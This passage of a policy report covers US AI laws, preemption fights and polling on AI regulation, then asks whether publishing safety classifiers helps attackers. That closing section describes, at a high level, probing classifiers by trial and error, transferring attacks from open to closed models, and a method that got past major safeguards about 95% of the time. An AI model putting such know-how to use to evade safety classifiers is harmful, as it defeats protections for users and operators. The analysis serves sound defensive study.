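Opposing camps supported the Take It Down Act, which is now federal law. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it after cases like that of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and its other supporters included victims' groups, Meta and Snap.

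The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are photographs or AI-made. Since May 2026, sites that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, which hash matching can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule.

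Civil-liberties groups objected mainly to that rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the act lacks safeguards against false requests, so people could use it to get lawful pictures or journalism removed. A small site with two days to decide has a strong incentive to delete material without checking it, or to rely on a filter that cannot judge consent. The foundation also feared that the rule would apply to encrypted messages.

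The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal penalties but opposed the removal rule as written. Critics also worried that a president could influence whom the FTC pursued. Trump added to that worry when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

These groups accepted that the images do serious harm but objected to the method of removing them. In its framework, the White House urges Congress to build on the Take It Down Act, but Kraus finds no concrete steps in that recommendation.

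The EU has gone further by banning AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated CSAM. The American act punishes people who publish such pictures and puts duties on sites that host them, but it places no duty on companies for making the generators.

### The Great American AI Act and the bargain over state laws

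One main reason a federal law appeals to advocates of rapid development is that it could override state laws. Trahan recalls that in 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

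Even without that authority, the administration can influence states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's senate let a Republican legislator's bill on advanced AI die after the administration sent a letter opposing it.

Obernolte and Trahan tried to settle the dispute with a trade. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. That could include choosing training data as well as testing for catastrophic risk.

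In return, developers of the most advanced models would have had new federal duties, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have received $100 million a year, up from the current $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, calls the office's planned role "quasi-regulatory" because it would also have run the transparency and auditing systems.

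The trade satisfied few people. Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" because states would lose powers while Congress did nothing about discrimination, consumer fraud or deepfakes. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), published the day the draft was released, reports that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

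The sponsors then moved the rules for advanced models into the narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, states could not add requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate organisations that deploy AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. This restriction targets laws in California, New York and Illinois, including Illinois's annual audit requirement.

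By the end of November 2026 Congress had passed neither version. Democrats had won both chambers, and Trahan was rewriting the bill to provide "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave stricter ones in force. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

It will also compete with other proposals. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for many bills on AI systems and data centres, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces an outline from another bipartisan group.

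Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* proposed that sceptics of preemption accept a broad form of it in exchange for a narrow but strong federal law on the most advanced models, with at least some light testing before release. Advocates of preemption would have avoided a patchwork of state rules. If federal law set only a floor, states could still impose stricter rules, so these advocates would have less reason to accept federal testing.

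A federal floor would also require someone to decide which state laws are more protective. If a state law required faster incident reports than the federal law but left out its audits, a court could reasonably call the state law either stronger or weaker. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued before the election that preemption would need support from both parties. It still does, because the Republican president can veto bills passed by the Democratic Congress.

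### Why these measures attract both camps

Both camps may support the shared measures because they deal with misuse and leave model development alone. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Andreessen Horowitz wants states to punish harmful uses of AI and Congress to take the lead on development. The Take It Down Act applies to people who publish intimate images without consent and to sites that host them. Rules on parental controls apply to a finished service. The sceptics also want mandatory tests and blocking powers, which neither advocate proposes and which apply to a developer before anyone has misused the model.

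But the White House also objects to some rules about use. It doesn't want states to heavily burden people who use AI for something they could lawfully do without it. Kraus thinks this may be aimed at Colorado's original AI law, which required companies to assess the risk of discrimination when they used AI in hiring or lending. Colorado has since replaced that law with a weaker one. Advocates' support for government testing is also hard to explain this way, because testers examine the model itself, possibly before anyone outside the company has used it.

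Established companies may also support these measures because they require little beyond what the companies already do. Meta and Snap were already removing abusive images when they backed the Take It Down Act, and a small rival might find it harder to meet a legal duty to do so. Large AI companies have similar reasons to support government testing if they already cooperate with it.

Low cost to incumbents is not enough to win a measure the support of both camps, though. The Center for AI Policy observes that most leading developers already publish risk frameworks, so requiring them should cost those developers little, yet neither Andreessen Horowitz nor the White House proposes to do so. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, says it worries about costs to them. And some measures in the White House framework would cost large companies money. Kraus counts parental controls, privacy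 for children and higher payments for electricity among the framework's most demanding items for the industry.

The pattern fits better if support from both camps depends on who decides whether a model is released. Under the measures both camps support, the developer still decides. The government can measure a model's abilities, parents can limit their children's use and the police can pursue a fraudster, but none of them can stop a release. This would explain why advocates can welcome testing without proposing that models be required to pass.

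It does not explain the White House's objection to holding developers liable for other people's crimes, because a developer facing lawsuits can still release its model. Cost is a more likely reason for that objection, since nobody can predict how much damage users might do. Winning votes may also be a motive, because protecting children is popular with voters of both parties.

### Whether easy measures displace harder ones

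Some sceptics worry that the agreement does harm. Leicht argues that voters care more about children and jobs than about catastrophic risk, so politicians will offer laws on those subjects that do nothing to control the most advanced models, and can then claim to have acted on AI. Public Citizen makes nearly the opposite complaint about the Great American AI Act, which dealt with catastrophic risk but would have weakened state protections against present harms.

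There is at least one example of displacement in the Senate's schedule. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation, due before the August recess, to concentrate on child safety. But negotiations on catastrophic risk continued in September, so the cancellation may only have delayed them.

Sceptics who favour a broad coalition reply that popular bills can carry less popular measures. For instance, a child-safety law could also give the government's testing office more power. Leicht, who presents this argument to reject it, expects legislators to drop such clauses when they need a final vote or the industry's consent. Child-safety groups would have little reason to risk their own bill for these clauses. Leading the Future could also spend its money opposing only those clauses.

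The coalition has fared better than Leicht predicted. In September 2026 Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter whose main demands were binding standards and mandatory audits for advanced AI. The signatories mentioned rules on children's chatbots only as a further measure that deserved attention. Leicht expected the midterm elections to make such legislation harder, but Trahan proposed a stricter FRONTIER Act after them. California has passed a content-marking law and a law on advanced models, so the easier measure did not crowd out the harder one there.

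None of this has yet produced a federal law on catastrophic risk, although the Take It Down Act is in force. But the easier measures can also help prepare for the harder ones. An office with $15 million a year would struggle to judge the models of companies that spend billions, so sceptics who want the government to be able to block a release need it to have the testing capacity that Andreessen Horowitz and the White House already support.

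## What surveys show about public support

Large majorities of Americans want labels on AI-generated content and safety tests for AI systems, and Democrats and Republicans give similar answers. But most people in both parties think AI is developing too quickly, so agreement between the parties may not include the minority who want it to move faster. The figures also depend heavily on the answer choices a poll offers, and several of the pollsters campaign on AI.

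### A survey that presents both sides

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports on a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The program briefed respondents on each proposal and asked them to judge arguments for and against it before they decided. Experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the material. Most polls, by contrast, ask for an instant opinion on policies that people may never have considered.

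In that survey, 80% of respondents wanted a clear label on every publicly shared deepfake (83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats), and 80% wanted to ban deepfakes from campaign advertisements. For AI that makes decisions in fields such as health care, banking and hiring, 79% wanted a government test before anyone could use it, 78% wanted audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government on request how they had trained the programs. Support for each proposal had changed by no more than four percentage points since March 2024.

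Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against the tests and audits convincing, such as the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. At least 36% must therefore have accepted an argument on each side (59 + 77 − 100), so many people chose regulation after agreeing that it has drawbacks. Their support is more likely to last through a campaign by opponents than the support of people who haven't heard the arguments, although reading a briefing is very different from seeing months of advertising.

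The tests this survey asked about would look for bias, security flaws and regulatory violations in software that makes decisions about people. The policy camps disagree more about tests that would determine whether a developer may release an advanced model. Someone could want the government to check hiring software without wanting it to delay a chatbot's release.

The program asked about similar proposals again in 2026. It surveyed 2,509 adults nationally in February, and 19,564 in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts in May and June. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) gives these levels of support:

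| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Range across states and districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label deepfakes that people share publicly | 86% | 88% | 89% | 82–91% |
| Ban deepfakes from campaign advertisements | 82% | 83% | 85% | 77–88% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | 80% | 85% | 79% | 75–83% |
| Test AI that makes critical decisions before use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 71–85% |
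| Audit such AI when it is already in use | 74% | 77% | 73% | 58–77% |

Part of the local variation is chance, because some district samples had only about 400 people and the margin of error reached 7.6 points. Even so, majorities of both parties supported every proposal in every state and district.

The program chose these questions because earlier surveys had already found support for them in both parties. The 2026 results can therefore show that the agreement extends to places with close elections, but not how much of AI policy the parties agree on. If a pollster tested ten proposals and then asked again about only the six that both parties supported, all six would probably win support from both parties again, even though the parties had split on the other four.

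### Three polls on labels

Two other pollsters also asked about labels in the summer of 2025. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84% agreed that AI-generated content on social media should be "clearly labeled and watermarked". Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* puts support for mandatory labels at 71%. With Maryland's 80%, the three figures span 13 points.

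Verasight's poll found lower support than Boston University's mainly because more people took no side, and the public was probably no more divided in one poll than in the other. Opposition was only 4% in the Boston University poll and 6% in Verasight's. In Verasight's poll, 15% chose "neither favor nor oppose" and 8% chose "not sure". Boston University offered a middle option, which 12% chose, but no "not sure". Among people who took a side, support was about 95% in the Boston University poll and 92% in Verasight's.

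The questions also differed. Boston University asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce more agreement than a neutral question. Its statement also combined a visible label with a watermark, which is usually invisible, so people who wanted only the label had no way to say so.

In the Boston University poll, 81% of respondents wanted social media companies to remove unauthorised deepfakes as they remove copyrighted music, and 79% wanted an appeals process for people who contest an AI-generated likeness of themselves. That process would help the people depicted, but not necessarily those whose lawful posts a company removed by mistake. Such mistaken removals were civil-liberties groups' main worry about the Take It Down Act.

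These polls provide much less evidence about abuse detection and safety classifiers, and the closest questions are about blame. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 70% of American voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI gives instructions to a terrorist, and the same share wanted them if an AI convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Classifiers could reduce both risks, but people who want the fines may still object to wrongful refusals or the scanning of private conversations, neither of which was in the question.

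### Forced choices on testing

The most detailed recent poll on testing comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Its *New Polling* describes the group's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" for action. In the institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports 72% support among both Democrats and Republicans.

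The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which Andreessen Horowitz and the White House favor. Voters preferred mandatory tests, which neither has proposed. The words "national security" may have made some people think of intelligence agencies, so the gap doesn't prove that voters want stricter tests than these two advocates do.

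The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards, which 78% picked, and no regulation, which 8% picked. The "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Even Andreessen Horowitz wants more rules than that, so the 8% is a poor estimate of support for its position.

An unpopular alternative can make a policy look popular. When the institute offered a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 21% chose it over mandatory standards and 63% chose it over no regulation. Support for a ban on local data centres, worded identically each time, fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safeguards.

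Wording can also change the gap between the parties. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in the institute's poll supported a "formal review process" before release. Its overall figure of 68% matches the result of a question that compared a review like the one for new drugs with a lighter approach. When the institute asked only whether people supported or opposed a formal review, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which fits this 2-point gap much better than the 12-point gap in the article.

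Polls that make people choose between two options can hide support for both. When the institute asked people to choose, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. A Fox News poll in May 2026 let people assign responsibility to both, and 54% assigned a great deal to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government. Many voters may therefore want both voluntary company safeguards and government rules.

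When voters in the same Fox poll had to choose between priorities, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% chose innovation (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). The age gap was much larger than the party gap: 66% of voters under 30 chose protection, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked about each priority separately in a September poll. About eight in ten people said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also gave high priority to innovation. The 19% in the Fox poll is therefore the share who would put innovation first, and many more people value it.

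### Opposite headlines on state laws

Polls on whether federal law should override state AI laws differ even more. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 71% preferred a single national policy to 50 separate state policies. TechNet represents technology companies, which would benefit from a single set of rules. Seven months later, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

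Both results can be right. Half of the institute's respondents wanted states to regulate until Congress acted, and another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. People in the first group would probably choose the national policy in TechNet's poll, which offered only 50 sets of rules as an alternative and had no "not sure" option. TechNet also didn't specify what the national policy would require or whether it would cancel state laws. In the same poll, 70% agreed that national standards could still let states deal with their own residents' concerns.

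TechNet asked its main question again near the end of the survey. By then people had answered a series of questions, nearly all favouring a national standard, about Chinese competition and the burden of state laws on startups. Support rose only slightly, from 71% to 75%, despite this prompting.

Toscano and Stone's survey found that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. Its publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against preemption. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university poll with no stake in the outcome, gives a less dramatic result: 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. TechNet's poll didn't let respondents say they were unsure, so it doesn't show how many had no opinion.

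Some polls are also more trustworthy than others because of how they recruit participants. AP-NORC and Annenberg draw on panels that recruit people at random. The AI Policy Institute and the Maryland program use online panels that people choose to join, then weight the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. Volunteers can still differ from everyone else in ways that weighting doesn't correct, such as how comfortable they are with technology.

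### Agreement between parties and agreement between camps

Most Americans in both parties share the sceptics' concern that AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's September poll held this view, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace.

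A poll could find that Democrats and Republicans agree on a rule even when the two policy camps completely disagree about it. Suppose that 80% of Americans support a labelling rule and the 8% who want faster development all oppose it. That 8% would be among the 20% who don't support the rule. If they were spread across both parties, each party could still show about 80% support.

The share of voters who count as advocates of faster AI development depends on the question. In January 2024, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* found that 24% favored faster development and 47% favored slowing down, after reading a reason for each. Toscano and Stone showed voters a statement by David Sacks, without naming him, that called for removing red tape to help American AI companies win; 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. When shown a statement by Marc Andreessen that developing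 AI was "a moral obligation", 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. If the advocates are the 35% who agreed with Sacks, at least 15 of those 35 percentage points, or over 40% of the advocates, must support any measure that has 80% support, since only 20% of voters don't support it.

None of these pollsters' reports compares support for labels, tests and other measures between people who want AI sped up and people who want it slowed, which would be the most useful comparison. TechNet counted how many of its respondents were optimistic about AI and how many used it daily, but its published results don't show how those groups answered the policy questions. The best substitutes are polls that compare how optimists, pessimists, and heavier and lighter users of AI view regulation in general.

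One of these surveys is *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also reports its winter results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

| Poll | Answer | By outlook or use | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Wants more regulation | People who love AI 57%, frequent users 62% | Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% |
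| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Expect a very positive impact 43%, very negative 83% | Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Heavy users 63%, non-users 71% | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% |

How much people use AI makes little difference. Heavy users and non-users are only eight points apart, compared with 24 points between the parties. Many people presumably use a chatbot at work without wanting it to improve faster. Outlook matters much more, with 40 points between the most optimistic and most pessimistic groups. Among the most optimistic, 53% think the current amount of regulation is about right.

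That optimistic group was about 7% of the sample, or around 90 people, so its figures could easily be off by ten points. Navigator's result for people who love AI is less divided than Annenberg's. Navigator asked what people wanted in future, while Annenberg asked them to judge what the government had done so far. A sizeable share of the public's AI enthusiasts want more rules, but these figures don't show whether they mean labels, child safety or tests before release.

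All these polls surveyed Americans, and none reports AI researchers' views separately. Europeans, who already have marking rules, may judge labels differently, and researchers may have firmer views on which tests would work.

### How much AI policy affects votes

People may support a measure without basing their vote on it. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

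Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) appear to contradict this, since more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor. But a voter can have several major factors and only one main reason, so someone who chose a candidate mainly because of grocery prices could also count data centres as a major factor. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where people could vote on the issue by itself.

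AI is becoming a higher priority. Navigator Research asked people to pick five issues for the president and Congress, and the share that included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. AI was then level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, at 61%. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters say it is essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question is a weak test of priorities because people can call any number of plans important, and some may care only about job protection.

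Toscano and Stone ran an experiment to measure how a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They told each person about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, chosen at random, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for holding AI companies liable for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for limiting state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in other states.

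Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but people were predicting their own behaviour while considering only one issue. In a real election, they would also know the candidate's views on prices and immigration. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

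Views on safety measures are also hard to infer from the election results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring rapid development struggled to turn their spending into victories, and that anger over data centres helped Democrats. But people may oppose a data centre because of its electricity and water use and have no view on watermarks or classifiers. In Annenberg's two polls, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

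## Whether publishing a tool helps attackers more than defenders

The pollsters asked people whether they wanted labels and tests, but not whether the public should be able to download the software behind them. Whether to release that software depends partly on who would learn more from it, the people it protects or the people trying to get past it. Specialists in codes, and later in computer security, have argued about this since the nineteenth century, and both sides of the dispute over AI safety tools borrow their arguments.

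### Secrets that are easy to replace

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military codes. One was that the system should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of this rule, which is that a code's security must depend only on its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public. A key is a secret number or phrase that users can change without changing the method.

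The principle makes sense because secrets leak, and some are much easier to replace than others. An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day, but if its safety depends on a secret method, one captured machine could force it to replace every machine it owns. Petitcolas concludes more generally that a security system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace.

Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about how to design a system, and it doesn't require publishing the design. A bank can choose a cipher that would stay secure if published and still keep its choice secret. The stronger claim, that publication makes a system safer, comes from the open-source movement, whose members argue that people find flaws sooner when more of them read the code. Opponents reply that attackers can read the code too.

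### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that publishing a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally under standard assumptions. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, lists those assumptions: the program has enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, finding one bug doesn't help anyone find another, people find bugs at random, and the developer fixes each bug as soon as someone finds it.

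Suppose that bug i causes a failure Eᵢ times per hour of testing, on average. The chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt), which falls quickly for obvious bugs and slowly for obscure ones. Anderson shows that when there are many bugs of both kinds, the program's overall failure rate after t hours is roughly

failure rate ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the code was at the start. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once every 10,000 hours. An attacker would therefore need about 10,000 hours to find a way in.

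Now suppose the source code is secret, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature software, so let λ be 5. If the testers also lack the code, they find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 hours with it. More bugs survive, and someone who had the code could find one in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker also lacks the code and works five times more slowly, so finding a bug still takes about 10,000 hours, as it would for any other value of λ.

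| Who has the source code | Hours of testing | Hours an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Neither | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Attackers only, after a theft | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Secrecy helps defenders when only they can inspect the system. Anderson expects this advantage to fade for mass-market software, because tens of thousands of customers without the code soon do far more testing than the company's staff. It may last longer for a closed AI classifier, because the developer can keep testing it with full access while attackers see only its decisions.

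Anderson says the result holds in an ideal world, and uses it to identify what favours attackers or defenders in practice. Vendors can be slow to fix bugs. IBM, for example, used to fix a mainframe bug the eighth time someone reported it. Hostile outsiders often find more flaws than evaluators the vendor pays. Bugs can also be related. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

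Anderson thinks attackers have a structural advantage when a system has a very large number of obscure bugs. For example, if a system has a million bugs and finding a particular one would take a billion hours, an attacker can find one in about 1,000 hours, because any of them will do. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about one in a thousand.

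### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why soldiers value secrecy and programmers distrust it (*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, 2001). The pit may stop the first trespasser, but it won't work for long if trespassers can return, learn where it is and tell their friends. Hackers can usually do all three, since they can easily attack software again and post what they learn online.

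Swire's 2004 article adds the benefit to defenders, which can be large or small whatever the benefit to attackers. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four combinations:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

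Disclosure does more good when many outsiders depend on a product and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to install a repair. Small websites that use a free classifier fit this description well. By contrast, a general has little reason to publish the location of a minefield, because the army knows who its own soldiers are and can order them to improve the defences.

In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a security mailing list, Swire described the project as an attempt to work out how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. He also agreed with the security specialist Adam Shostack that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. This makes the model less useful in close cases.

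Attackers can learn about a closed chatbot classifier even if the company that owns it publishes nothing. They can send a message, see whether the classifier blocks it, change the message and try again. But the company can limit attempts, ban accounts and study what people tried. Someone who downloads a published classifier can make millions of attempts on their own computer without anyone noticing.

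Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because a burglar who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about it. Investigations of linked accounts are similar, since the people running a fraud may never find out what gave them away. A company could therefore have good reasons to publish its classifier but keep secret the signals it uses to connect accounts.

### How classifiers differ from ordinary software

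Most watermark detectors depend on a secret key, but a safety classifier has no obvious equivalent. The closest things are the written policy and the threshold, which an operator can change within minutes. Neither offers much protection, because attackers can estimate a threshold by trial and error, and a trick that makes a model ignore its instructions may work under any policy. Retraining changes the classifier itself but takes much longer. Anthropic took several weeks to retrain its biology classifier when it was too strict.

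Developers also can't fix a classifier's mistakes one by one. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line without changing the rest of the program. A classifier makes mistakes because it has learned an imperfect boundary between harmful and harmless text. If developers retrain it to catch one disguised request, it may still miss a slightly different one or start blocking innocent questions that resemble the request. This looks more like Anderson's example of a million obscure bugs than the ideal case in which repairs keep pace with discoveries.

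Fixes spread slowly to downloaded copies. A company that runs its own classifier can replace it for everyone at once, but it can't recall or update copies on other people's machines. Each operator has to learn about the new version, install it and choose a new threshold. Anderson noted that most attacks on computer networks already exploited flaws for which fixes had been published but not installed. Attackers could likewise exploit flaws in old copies of an open classifier for years after a fix is released.

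Nobel and colleagues point out that outsiders can't improve an open-weight model the way programmers improve Linux. A programmer can send the Linux maintainers a specific change, and the maintainers can read it and judge its effects. Someone who has only a model's weights can't predict the effect of a change well enough to propose one like this. They can retrain their own copy, but they may have to repeat the work when the developer releases a new version.

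Two classifiers may share a weakness because their developers used similar data or started from the same general model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) notes that attacks developed on a stand-in model can succeed against another, but work less well when the two differ in training data or design. An attacker who practices on an open classifier is therefore better prepared to attack closely related systems than unrelated ones. Operators who retrain their own copies may get some protection because those copies then differ from the open version.

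Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against copying the publishing practices of computer security. They argue that publication favours defenders of software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Many misuses of AI instead exploit human habits that can't be fixed this way, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

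Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss Grover, a fake-news generator whose developers built a detector for its articles. The articles that got past the detector were harder for it to catch, unless the developers trained it on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. It is one of several considerations in their framework, which leaves out benefits such as better science and accountability.

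Others think the lessons of computer security do carry over. François and colleagues quote a 2024 article by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which describes a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than they help adversaries. Part of the agency's reasoning is that adversaries will often get the tools anyway. This applies better to a hacking program that criminals can copy or rebuild than to the weights of a closed classifier, which an attacker would have to steal.

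### The dispute over gpt-oss-safeguard

These arguments came up again when OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, its classifier that applies a written policy. Nolan (2025) interviewed three researchers for *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, and they judged the risk differently.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Canadian institute Mila, said publication could help attackers as well as defenders, and would make it easier to get past these classifiers "and other similar safeguards". Easier ways past safeguards would also affect people who never installed the tool. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on its internal Safety Reasoner, so the two may well share weaknesses. Nolan reports that automated attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, though researchers don't fully understand why.

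Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "some kind of short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long run. Security researchers can study an open classifier closely and may find ways to make it more resistant to attack without making it less accurate. Mavroudis also thought OpenAI probably saw little danger to its main products, because it has other safeguards and teams that test them. A small company that downloads the classifier may not have other safeguards or a testing team.

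The long-run benefit of publishing a classifier depends on someone using what researchers learn from it to build a better one, and on operators installing the replacement. Cryptographers have done this for decades, replacing weak ciphers with ones that survived years of public attack. It is less clear that AI researchers can do the same, because nobody has yet found a way to train a classifier that reliably withstands an attacker who keeps looking for ways around it.

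Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined people "are likely to be successful anyway". His group had accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. If determined attackers are likely to succeed anyway, releasing a classifier openly adds little risk and still gives developers a way to stop less determined people.

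Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a small company's chatbot, and 50 of them are skilled. A free classifier that stops 20% of the skilled attackers and 90% of the other 950 would stop 865 people (10 skilled and 855 others). If publishing the classifier lets every skilled attacker evade it, it still stops 855, which is far better than having no classifier. But if one skilled attacker also posts instructions that half of the others follow, it stops only about 428. Trager's argument is therefore strongest where evasion takes skill that people can't easily pass on.

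Determined attackers are also less certain to succeed against some closed systems. Testers found only one serious way past Anthropic's latest constitutional classifiers, which cover a narrow set of weapons-related questions. Publishing that kind of tool could give attackers an advantage they don't already have.

### How open and closed classifiers hold up

Tests show that open classifiers can have serious weaknesses despite good published scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Three classifiers in the Llama Guard family let through at least 97% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

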